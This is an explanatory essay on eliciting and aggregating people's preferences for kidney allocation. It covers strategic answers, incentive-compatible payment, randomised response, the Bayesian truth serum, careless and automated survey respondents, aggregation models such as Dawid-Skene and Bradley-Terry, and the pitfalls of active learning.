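*Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) illustrates strategic answers with a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.

| Share of voters | Where they rank Bush | Where they rank Gore | Where they rank Nader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
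| 20% | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| 20% | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| 11% | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

If everyone votes honestly, Bush wins with 49 per cent against 40 for Gore and 11 for Nader. If Nader's supporters vote for Gore instead, Gore wins 51 to 49 and they get their second choice rather than their third.

Changing the voting rule can't fully solve the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved what is now called the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. It applies to any rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more alternatives, doesn't use chance, and allows each alternative to win under some combination of votes. Under such a rule, either one particular voter always gets her favourite, or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard's result covers ballots of any form, so asking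 for scores or pairwise choices instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem.

With only two alternatives, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, because a vote for the alternative you like less can only help it win. A pairwise question about kidney patients also has two alternatives, but a hospital that pools the answers into weights will apply those weights to every patient. A respondent may therefore gain by picking the patient she likes less in order to shift the weights.

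Suppose five respondents say how many years of life a year of waiting is worth, and their true views are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. If the hospital uses the average, honest answers give 2, but the last respondent can get the 5 she wants by claiming 20. If the hospital uses the median, honest answers give 1.5, and she can't gain by exaggerating. Any answer above 1.5 leaves the median unchanged, and a lower one moves it further from 5.

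The theorem assumes that voters can have any ranking, so it does not rule out using the median when their rankings are restricted. Endriss explains that the median works for an odd number of voters if each has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it on either side. That assumption is reasonable for a single weight, but much less so for a list of patients who differ in several ways, because the patients may have no natural order.

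Freedman and colleagues' participants had little reason to answer strategically, since each was one of 289 people answering about imaginary patients. A patients' association responding to a consultation on a real kidney policy would have a much stronger reason. It wouldn't need to know how others had answered, because it would be obvious which way to exaggerate. The same applies to a system such as WeBuildAI, where models vote on people's behalf and a participant could exaggerate her answers so that her model votes strategically.

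### Paying for one answer chosen at random

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. If a hospital drew one respondent at random and followed her ranking, nobody could gain by misreporting. Economists use a similar idea when one person answers many questions for real rewards.

Paying for every answer can encourage people to misreport. Ohio State University gives the example of someone who makes several choices between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. She may dislike risk and still choose the stock every time, because a collection of different stocks can be fairly safe. Her answers would then reflect her view of the collection rather than of each stock.

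Now suppose she answers ten questions and the experimenter rolls a ten-sided die to decide which answer to carry out. Her third answer matters only if the die shows three. In that case she receives whatever she chose, so she should choose what she prefers.

This reasoning assumes that she likes the whole arrangement more if the prize for one result of the die roll improves and the other prizes stay the same. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) proves that, under this assumption alone, paying for one randomly chosen answer is essentially the only *incentive-compatible* procedure, meaning one under which a truthful answer is in the respondent's own interest.

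The assumption can fail for people who value certainty. Someone might take a sure $5 over an 80 per cent chance of $7 if that were the only question. When it is one of ten and a die roll determines which one counts, the $5 is no longer certain, so she may take the risk instead.

Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, tested random payment with 1,003 people online. Participants first made a series of choices, knowing that the researchers might pay them for one choice picked at random. They then answered one of the questions again, and about half knew that this last answer alone would determine their payment. Random payment changed the pattern of answers on two of the four questions tested this way.

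Random payment did not significantly affect the choice between $5 and an 80 per cent chance of $7, but it did affect the choice between a 25 per cent chance of $5 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. The second question is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so under standard theory people should choose the safer option in both or the riskier option in both. Under random payment, 59 per cent did so. When Calford and Chakraborty replaced the distorted answers with answers that participants knew would count, 69 per cent did. If that estimate is right, the payment method caused about a quarter of the apparent violations, though the margin of error on the 69 per cent is 8 points either way. Earlier experiments, most of them smaller, gave conflicting results on whether random payment distorts choices.

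The layout of the questions also matters. *Separated Decisions* (Brown and Healy, 2018) found that random payment failed when participants saw all the choices in one list, but worked when each choice appeared on its own screen in random order. With separate screens, more people gave answers that seemed intransitive. Brown and Healy conclude that these inconsistencies must be part of people's preferences, because participants had no reason to misreport. But the inconsistencies could also be mistakes, which payment doesn't always prevent.

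### What payment can reveal

Researchers often want to know only one thing about a person's preferences. *Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) proves that this can be harder to learn than her whole ranking. The table shows what a researcher can learn about someone's preferences over three items, x, y and z, if the only reward is one of the items and telling the truth must be strictly better than lying.

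| What the researcher asks for | Can payment make truth the best answer? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite | Yes | Give her the item she names |
| Her full ranking | Yes | Draw two items at random and give her the one she ranked higher |
| Her least favourite | Yes, if she trusts the odds | Give her one of the other two, with equal chances |
| Whether x is her favourite | No | |
| Which item she ranks second | No | |

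A researcher who asks only whether x is the respondent's favourite can't give every respondent a reason to tell the truth. Suppose one person ranks the items y, x, z from best to worst, and another ranks them z, x, y, so both should say "no". For the first person to be sure of doing better by telling the truth, "no" must give her y at least as often as "yes" does, and z no more often. For the second person, "no" must give z at least as often as "yes" does, and y no more often. Both conditions hold only if the two answers give the same chance of every item, and then neither person has any reason to tell the truth.

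The same two people rank x second, so the argument also rules out asking only for the second choice. This example is from Azrieli, Chambers and Healy's draft *Coarse Preference Elicitation* (2019).

If the respondent may not trust the odds, a researcher can elicit exactly the information that a list of choices would reveal. This includes pairwise comparisons, because each one is a choice. It usually doesn't include the answer to a question such as "Do your preferences satisfy this axiom?", so the researcher has to ask for choices that reveal more than she needs and work out the answer herself.

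These proofs assume that people have complete, transitive preferences and are never indifferent between two items, so they don't apply to a respondent who can't compare two patients or whose preferences form a cycle. The reward also has to be one of the alternatives, so in a kidney study the respondent would have to believe that one of her answers might decide which real patient receives a transplant. No hospital could allow that, but a researcher studying charities could make a real donation to the one the respondent picked in a randomly drawn question.

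### Surveys without real payment

Most surveys pay a flat fee or nothing, so respondents lose no money by answering inaccurately. Economists measure the effect by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. The difference is called *hypothetical bias*. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found that stated amounts averaged about 3.2 times the real ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which analysed 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates the ratio at about two.

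The difference between these estimates is not surprising, because a few extreme results can greatly change an average. For example, if four studies found ratios of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 and a fifth found 10.6, the average would be 3.2, although people in four of the five studies overstated by half or less. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* notes that outliers are common in this kind of analysis and that some researchers have removed them arbitrarily.

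The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that researchers shouldn't treat all surveys as hypothetical. If a respondent believes the results may influence something she cares about, she has a reason to answer in her own interest, and her answer is informative. If she is certain the results will have no effect, economic theory doesn't predict what she will say.

Even when answers have consequences, whether a respondent benefits from telling the truth depends on the question. Suppose cleaner air is worth $50 a year to her. If the government will fund it with a $40 tax when most respondents say yes, she should say yes, and if the tax is $60, she should say no. But if a charity asks how much she would donate, she should name a large sum so the project goes ahead, and then give little. Some of the measured bias may therefore be strategic rather than a result of the payment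 being hypothetical.

A field experiment by Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau (2012) supports part of this argument. They found that people could answer truthfully without direct financial consequences, provided they thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

Respondents to a kidney survey pay nothing whichever patient they choose, so they have no price to overstate. They also never have to face the patient they turn down, and we can infer little from the ratios for payments about how their choices would change if they had to.

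### Answers people are embarrassed to give

A respondent with no wish to influence policy may still hide a view that would embarrass her. For example, she may want the kidney to go to a patient of her own ethnic group but not want the interviewer to know. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, which lets researchers estimate how common such a view is without learning who holds it.

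The respondent privately draws a card. With probability 0.7 it says "I would favour a patient of my own ethnic group", and with probability 0.3 it says the opposite. She answers only "true" or "false", and the interviewer never sees the card. If π is the share of people who hold the view, the expected share of "true" answers is

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

If 42 per cent of respondents answer "true", then 0.3 + 0.4π = 0.42, so π = 0.3, or 30 per cent.

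A "true" answer is only weak evidence that the person who gives it holds the view. Half of those who say "true" hold it (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.42), compared with 30 per cent of everyone. This privacy requires a larger sample. In this example, the researcher needs about seven times as many respondents to match the precision of honest answers to a direct question.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. If a tenth of respondents answer "false" regardless of the card or their own view, the share of "true" answers falls from 42 to 37.8 per cent, and the estimate falls from 30 to 19.5 per cent. In nine experiments published in 2018, Leslie John and colleagues found that the method sometimes gave lower estimates than direct questions, and even negative ones. They attribute this to respondents who worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission.

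In 2004, the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method that rewards honesty even when nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how other people will answer. She earns points for an accurate prediction and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The method relies on the tendency of people who hold an opinion to think it more common than other people do.

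For example, suppose everyone believes that either 60 or 20 per cent of the public would use a lottery for close kidney cases, and thinks the two equally likely. A supporter treats her own view as evidence that support is high, so by Bayes' rule she gives the 60 per cent figure a probability of 3/4 and predicts 50 per cent support. An opponent gives it a probability of 1/3 and predicts 33 per cent. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of people's predictions for it.

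| Actual support | Mean prediction of support | Score for "support" | Score for "oppose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | 36% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

The supporter expects to score 0.11 if she is honest and −0.19 if she lies. The opponent expects 0.05 from honesty and −0.28 from lying. Both do better by telling the truth, although nobody knows which row of the table is correct.

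The method requires a large sample, so that no single answer affects the averages. Respondents must also start with the same beliefs, update on their own opinions by Bayes' rule and care about their expected score. Even then, honesty is the best reply only if others are honest. These are strong assumptions. It seems unlikely that many respondents could work out for themselves that honesty gives them the highest expected score, and in practice researchers often just tell them.

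In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec made donations to charity depend on how truthful the answers seemed. With this incentive, 1.7 per cent of respondents admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent without it. The higher rate probably reflects more honesty, since few people would falsely confess to fraud, but admissions were so rare that a few careless answers could also have affected the figures.

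### Careless and automated respondents

Careless answers distort measured support the most for rare opinions. If a tenth of respondents choose at random between two options, a view held by 2 per cent of the others appears to have 6.8 per cent support, more than three times the true figure, while a view held by 90 per cent of them appears to have 86 per cent, only slightly too low.

Researchers try to identify careless respondents with *attention checks*, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. In each session of their larger study, Keswani and colleagues included two pairs of patients in which one patient would gain no years of life from the transplant and was certain to reject the kidney. Of 1,410 participants, 183 failed at least one check. Someone who clicks at random passes both checks in a session a quarter of the time. If all 183 had clicked at random in a single session,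 we would expect about 61 other participants to have clicked at random and passed both checks.

The checks are also easy to pass with only a little attention. In both pairs, the patient who could benefit was at least as good on all eight features, so a participant who read one row and chose the better number would usually pass. Such checks catch people who ignore the question but miss those who oversimplify it. Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances (2014) found that passing stricter checks was related to politically relevant characteristics, so removing everyone who fails can make a sample less representative.

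Language models can now pass the attention checks used in surveys. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys as if it were a person with a particular background. It remembered its earlier answers, kept them consistent with that background and passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

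His experiment shows what a program can do, but it doesn't measure how many survey respondents are already programs. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) found that about a third of the participants they surveyed on an online platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Writing those answers takes more effort than picking a patient, and the figure depends on participants admitting that they used a model.

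Automated respondents could make a kidney survey look better than it is. A program that remembers its answers would repeat them whenever a question came up again, which would raise response stability. Automated answers could also hide indecision, since the language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested chose to flip a coin less often than people did. A researcher who kept only the most consistent respondents might therefore select programs over people.

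### People who are wrong about their own views

A respondent can read carefully, answer sincerely and still misreport her preferences. In *choice-blindness* experiments, researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether she notices. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked people to rate moral statements on a paper form, then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one change, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

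Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with political opinions before a Swedish general election. They altered answers so that a participant's overall score supported the opposing coalition. Participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of participants accepted the altered overall score as their own.

These experiments are strong evidence that people can sincerely explain a view they never expressed, but weaker evidence that people have no views of their own. A participant may trust the form more than her memory, or may not want to accuse the researcher of a mistake. She may also hold her original view weakly and see good arguments on both sides. Even so, a researcher who asks respondents why they chose a patient can't assume that a fluent explanation describes what caused the choice.

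Keswani and colleagues compared people's accounts of their decisions with the choices they made. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how strongly each of the eight features had influenced them, from −3 to 3. They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers calculated each feature's importance by fitting models to the participants' choices and using *Shapley values*, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions.

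The difference between the ratings and the fitted importance appears to have been largest for people whose answers were most stable. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on only a few features but said that others mattered too. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between groups was only just significant (p = 0.05) and the researchers found no significant difference when they used the rankings or the written descriptions instead of the ratings.

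The rating scale may also have produced some of the gap. Suppose years of life account for 80 per cent of a respondent's fitted importance and four other features for 5 per cent each. If she wants to acknowledge that the other features matter, the best she can do is give years of life a 3 and each of the others a 1. Years of life then receive 3/7 of her total, or 43 per cent. She would seem to misjudge her own reasons even if she understood them perfectly. The fitted importance is itself an estimate, so some of the gap may also come from the model.

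### What incentives can repair

Incentives work only if respondents know their preferences and have a reason not to report them, so they are most useful against strategic answers. A researcher who controls the outcome can tie it to one randomly chosen answer. Otherwise, she can still use the results in a way that gives respondents little to gain from exaggerating, as the hospital does when it takes the median weight instead of the average.

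Incentives are less useful when a truthful answer would be embarrassing, because the payment has to be worth more to the respondent than her reputation. Protecting her privacy may be cheaper, if she trusts the method. Payment can make careless respondents read more closely, but researchers can reward them only for passing checks, not for giving the right answer to a contested moral question. Higher pay also gives people more reason to run programs that answer surveys for them.

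Paying a respondent can't make her report a preference she doesn't have or doesn't know she has. Grether and Plott's paid participants still reversed their preferences, and someone who has just defended an answer she never gave would probably defend it just as sincerely if she were offered $100 to tell the truth. To find such errors, a researcher has to compare the respondent's answers with other evidence, such as her choices in a different format, and show her where they conflict.

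## Disagreement between respondents treated as error

Researchers can also look for errors by comparing respondents with one another. If nine people pick patient A and one picks B, a researcher may conclude that the tenth made a mistake. In active learning, the researcher treats a respondent as an oracle trusted to report her own preference, but here he treats all respondents as fallible oracles about one correct answer. Freedman and colleagues did this when they read votes as evidence of an "underlying truth".

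### Estimating the truth and the witnesses together

The standard method comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to combine the judgments of several doctors who had rated the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic. In their model, each patient has a true rating that nobody observes, and each doctor has her own error rates. If we knew the true ratings, we could count each doctor's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the most probable ratings. We know neither, so the method alternates between them. With two possible answers and one error rate per person, it works like this:

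1. For each question, take the share of votes for an answer as the probability that it is correct.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy as the average probability of the answers she gave.
3. Recalculate the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Someone with an accuracy of 80 per cent multiplies the odds of her answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The full model also lets a doctor's error rate depend on the true rating, since she may miss unfit patients more often than she misjudges fit ones. It assumes that the doctors' errors are independent given the true rating.

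Suppose five people answer a survey that asks which patient in each pair should get a kidney, and none of them makes a mistake. Three always favour the patient who would gain more years of life, and two always favour the one who has waited longer. The two groups choose the same patient in half of the pairs and different patients in the other half.

| Round | Probability that the three are right when the groups disagree | Estimated accuracy of the three | Estimated accuracy of the two |
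|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 92% | 96% | 54% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 100% | 50% |

The model estimates that three respondents are always accurate and that two are accurate 50 per cent of the time, the same as a coin toss. An accuracy of 50 per cent multiplies the odds by one, so the answers of those two have no effect on the result. Both followed a principle consistently, but the model can represent their disagreement only as error. Ignoring answers in this way may be right for a doctor who contradicts reliable colleagues half the time.

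### Two readings of the same vote

Pooling witnesses can work very well when a question has a right answer. If 11 people answer independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 11. With 101 people, the chance that the majority is right rises to about 98 per cent. This is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, and it depends on people being right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding people lowers that chance further. Shared mistakes also weaken the result, because the theorem assumes that people make errors independently, and they don't if they all overestimate how long young patients will live.

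If the question has no right answer, a 60 to 40 split shows only that people disagree. A larger sample measures the split more precisely, but doesn't show that the 60 per cent are right. Someone who believes in moral truth could still apply the theorem to kidney allocation, but she would need a reason to think that people are right more often than not, and she has no list of correct answers to check this against.

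Respondents who disagree about who should get a kidney may disagree about how many years a transplant would add, which is a factual question, and about how much those years should count relative to waiting time, which is not obviously one. A survey that asks the two questions separately can pool answers to the first as evidence and report answers to the second as a division of opinion.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when each anonymous respondent must choose one of two options, a split in their answers reveals little. An even split is compatible with three very different populations.

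| Population | If we ask the same person twice | If we allow "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | Half change their answer | Nobody uses it |
| Half always pick A and half always pick B | Nobody changes | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference, but the survey forces a choice | Half change their answer | Everyone uses it |

The two extra questions together separate all three populations, but neither does so alone. Repeating a question also measures how much of the disagreement lasts. The researchers show that lasting differences account for the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with herself.

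In the kidney data from the stability study, one pair split respondents 53 to 47. On that pair, two different people would disagree about 50 per cent of the time, and one person asked twice would disagree with herself about 20 per cent of the time. As a rough estimate, lasting differences between people therefore explain three-fifths of the disagreement between respondents on this pair. These differences may not be about values, because a person can make the same factual mistake every time.

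Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. Their proofs also assume that people without a preference choose evenly between the options when forced to pick. In McElfresh and colleagues' coin-flip results, however, many undecided people seem to have favoured the more popular patient.

### What one fit does to a divided public

Pooling can also hide how strongly people care. Suppose a hospital asks the public to compare two allocation rules, a and b. Rule a is better by 1 point of utility for 80 per cent of people, while rule b is better by 10 points for the other 20 per cent, perhaps because rule a would exclude patients like them. Suppose also that a point means the same for everyone, which choices alone can't establish.

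Suppose 80 per cent of respondents prefer rule a to rule b by 1 point of utility, and the other 20 per cent prefer rule b by 10 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority choose rule a 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never do, so rule a gets 0.8 × 0.73, or about 58 per cent, of all answers. A single fit to the pooled data puts rule a ahead by 0.34 points, but the average difference in utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which favours rule b. Raising the minority's stake from 10 points to 100 would hardly change the fit, because they already choose rule b nearly every time.

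The majority's influence depends on how reliably they answer. If they preferred *a* by only 0.2 points, they would choose it 55 per cent of the time, and *b* would win the pooled fit. If they answered without noise, *a* would get 80 per cent of the answers even with a preference of only 0.001 points.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse such fits in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model, including who gave them. If respondents compare every pair equally often, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks the alternatives by *Borda count*, the average probability that respondents choose an alternative over the others. In the earlier example, the fit ranked patient b first, although a beat both other patients, because a large win over c raised b's average.

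The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are. Some methods can recover it in certain cases, such as when the hidden variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every alternative. That condition fails when one alternative matters a great deal to one group. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If most users come from wealthier families and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. But Siththaranjan and colleagues don't recommend average utility in every case, since it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

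*Direct preference optimization* has the same problem, even though it trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate utility model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this method also follows the Borda count.

### Whether pooled answers can reveal hidden groups

A researcher who suspects that the public contains several groups could fit a mixture with separate Bradley-Terry utilities for each group. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that pairwise comparisons alone don't always determine such a mixture, even with two groups and unlimited data, because different mixtures can produce the same percentages on every pair. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) established a similar limit for full rankings.

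Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a simple example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half the public favours younger patients and the other half favours older ones just as strongly. Whenever the first group chooses a patient with probability p, the second chooses the same patient with probability 1 − p, so every pair splits evenly. The overall split is the same whether both groups care a lot, both care a little or everyone tosses a coin.

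Such exact coincidences are rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that, with two groups, the true utilities can be recovered except in a vanishingly small set of cases. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this result requires at least five alternatives and comparisons between all of them. In practice, recovering the utilities may still take an enormous sample if the population is merely close to an exceptional case.

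Offering a third option can help distinguish disagreement from random choice. Suppose the survey shows patients aged 30, 50 and 70, and the first group assigns them utilities of 2, 0 and −2, while the second assigns −2, 0 and 2. Each group picks the 50-year-old about 12 per cent of the time, whereas people choosing at random would pick him 33 per cent of the time. His low share shows that the public is divided, even though every pairwise comparison would split evenly.

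Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that a single choice among three options from each person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The result assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that those features vary enough between questions. Recovery requires more if each alternative has its own unrelated score. *MoPLEx* (2026) notes that rankings of m alternatives can't guarantee the recovery of k groups when m ≤ 2k − 1, so three groups require rankings of at least six alternatives. In its synthetic test with three and four groups, pairwise data did no better than random guessing.

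These limits apply when researchers don't know which answers came from the same person. Suppose one group chooses the younger patient 90 per cent of the time and another group of equal size does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone who chooses the younger patient in a single question has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first group. If she does so in four questions out of five, her chance is 99.9 per cent. Freedman and colleagues had 28 answers from each participant, so they had the information to look for groups before pooling the answers.

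### Averaging people's weights

Fitting a model for each person avoids this loss of information, but the researcher still has to combine the models. For the Moral Machine, Noothigattu and colleagues averaged people's weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examine how averaging affects minorities. They assume two groups, and that everyone within a group has the same weights and reports them directly. They also scale each person's weight vector to the same length and assume that the alternatives vary equally in every direction.

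We can then draw each group's weights as an arrow of length one. If the angle between the arrows is θ, the groups disagree on a share θ/180° of all pairs. The average points somewhere between them, at an angle φ from the majority's arrow. For a minority with a share α of the population,

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority wins a share φ/θ of the contested cases. The table gives the results for a minority of 30 per cent.

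| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Contested cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worst when the groups disagree most, because their nearly opposite weights cancel and the remainder favors the majority. Strategic reporting makes this worse, because the majority then wins every contested case whenever a stable outcome exists.

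Real groups aren't uniform and real dilemmas don't vary equally in every direction, so these percentages aren't predictions for self-driving cars. The equal lengths also matter because they stop people who answer more consistently from having more influence on the average. Averaging is no harsher on a minority than a separate public vote on each case, in which a minority of 30 per cent would win none of the contested cases. Taking the median of each weight, which made exaggeration pointless in the earlier example, has the same result here as voting.

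### Keeping respondents apart

Several methods avoid turning a disagreement into a single score for each alternative, or at least postpone it. They need different information about individuals.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | Which answers came from the same person, or choices among three or more options | Utilities for each group |
| Distribution of scores | Only pooled comparisons | A range of scores for each alternative |
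| Voting over individual models | Enough answers to fit a model of each person | A collective decision for each case |
| Middle ground | Each person's own statements | Statements that conflict with no single statement anyone made |

Chidambaram and colleagues fit their mixture with the same alternating procedure as Dawid and Skene, but replace the one hidden truth with several hidden groups. The program estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group, refits a language model for each group using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. It then trains a single model to minimise the most that any group loses by not having its own model. This protects small groups, but the researcher must choose the number of groups, and a different number can change which group counts as worst off.

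Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of scores for each alternative. They tested this on feedback from raters who had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others who had judged how harmless they were. A standard model trained on both sets scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of each one's distribution reduced this to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, but was about 2 percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

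The method needs the least data, but it still has the limits of pooled comparisons. In the even split over age, the version that fits a mean and a spread for each patient would give every patient the same mean. Any spread would then fit equally well, so the results wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

Fitting a separate model to each respondent preserves their disagreements, and WeBuildAI combines the rankings from such models by Borda count. But models fitted to the same respondent's answers from different sessions often disagree, so some of the rankings will misrepresent the respondents. If a hospital instead followed the model of one person drawn at random, a minority of 30 per cent would get its way in 30 per cent of contested cases on average. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who was not drawn.

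In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) look for statements that all sides could accept. In their example, one person would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would do the opposite. A possible middle ground is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children, with no dogs in either group. This follows from the first person's choice and is compatible with the second's, since the dogs may have been the reason for it.

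Each statement in a middle ground has to be compatible with every individual statement anyone made, but it may still conflict with several of one person's statements taken together. George and Ozaki prove that a middle ground may not exist and that there may be more than one. Even when there is exactly one, it may not settle the case at hand. In the example, it doesn't determine which group to save when the dogs are there.

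## Choosing the next question by trusting earlier answers

To fit a separate model for each respondent, a researcher needs enough answers from each one, but people tire of questions. Active learning reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on the answers so far. If an early answer is wrong, the program may also choose later questions badly.

### Eliminating hypotheses

The simplest version starts with a list of hypotheses about what the respondent prefers and repeats three steps:

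1. Find the question that comes closest to dividing the remaining hypotheses in half, with each half predicting a different answer.
2. Ask it.
3. Discard every hypothesis that predicted the other answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many years of life a respondent thinks a year of waiting is worth. He lists 16 hypotheses, from 0.25 to 4 in steps of 0.25. Her true value is 2. In every question, patient B has waited eight years longer than patient A, and the program varies how many more years of life A would gain than B.

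| Question | A's extra years of life | Her answer | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | A | 0.25 to 2 |
| 2 | 9 | B | 1.25 to 2 |
| 3 | 13 | B | 1.75 and 2 |
| 4 | 15 | B | 2 |

Each answer halves the list of hypotheses, so four correct answers single out one of 16, and ten single out one of 1,024. Random questions shorten the list more slowly because the remaining hypotheses often all predict the same answer, but those redundant questions are the ones that could expose a mistake.

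Now suppose each answer has a 14 per cent chance of being wrong, roughly the rate on the controversial kidney questions. The true hypothesis survives all four questions with probability 0.86⁴, or about 55 per cent. Otherwise the program permanently discards it. If the respondent gets only the second question wrong, the program ends with a value of 1, half the true value. The researcher gets no warning, because every possible sequence of four answers fits exactly one hypothesis.

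### Why the program asks about close calls

The program asks questions on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. As these hypotheses get closer to the respondent's true view, the questions become close calls for her. In the example, B's longer wait is worth 16 years of life to her, and the first question compares it with 17 years and the last with 15. As noted earlier, answers to close calls are the least stable.

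The error rate then varies by question. If the respondent follows the Bradley-Terry model and each year of life is worth one point of utility, she answers the second question correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and the third 95 per cent. But she answers the first and last questions correctly only 73 per cent of the time each, so the true hypothesis remains after all four questions about 51 per cent of the time.

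However, mistakes on close calls do less damage than lapses on easy questions. If she gets only the first question wrong, the program ends at 2.25, and if she gets only the last one wrong, it ends at 1.75, both of which are close to the true value.

### Simulated respondents who break the assumptions

In simulations published in 2024, Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two active methods. At each step, both active methods choose from 1,000 candidate pairs. The first fits a linear rule to the answers so far and asks about the pair whose predicted utilities are closest. The second is Bayesian. It keeps a probability distribution over possible utilities and picks the question expected to reveal the most about them:

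information = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the utilities were known)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. If both predict that the respondent will choose A half the time, her answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about which hypothesis is true (1 − 1 = 0). If one predicts A 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, her answer provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. The Bayesian method therefore avoids questions that would be a coin toss under every hypothesis, but the closest-pair method can still ask them.

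Each simulated respondent had a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of 3 to 15 features, and answered 5 to 50 questions. The researchers fitted a linear rule to the answers and measured how often it predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 other comparisons, averaging over 50 respondents. When preferences were stable and linear and answers had no noise, both active methods led to more accurate predictions than random questions in every setting. The researchers then violated these assumptions one at a time.

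| Broken assumption | Where active learning still won | Where it lost its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stay the same | Often with 5 features, for the Bayesian method | 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions |
| The fitted formula is right | Few interactions between features, or few missing features | If-then rules with few features; many missing features |
| No response noise | Bayesian method, even with a lot of noise | Closest-pair method with a lot of noise |
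| No preference noise | Very little noise | Almost every other noise level |

In some cases in the last column, active learning did worse than random questions. This happened mainly when respondents changed their preferences late and had many features to consider. Some of these respondents dropped all features but one, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods had the most trouble with complete switches. Both methods recovered well when respondents simplified less drastically, keeping their four most important features.

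Outdated answers distort the fit however the researcher picks questions. In active learning, the program also uses those answers to decide what to ask next, so it ends up refining a view the respondent no longer holds. A wrong formula can cause similar trouble, because the fit then depends on which pairs the survey includes, and the program uses that formula to select them.

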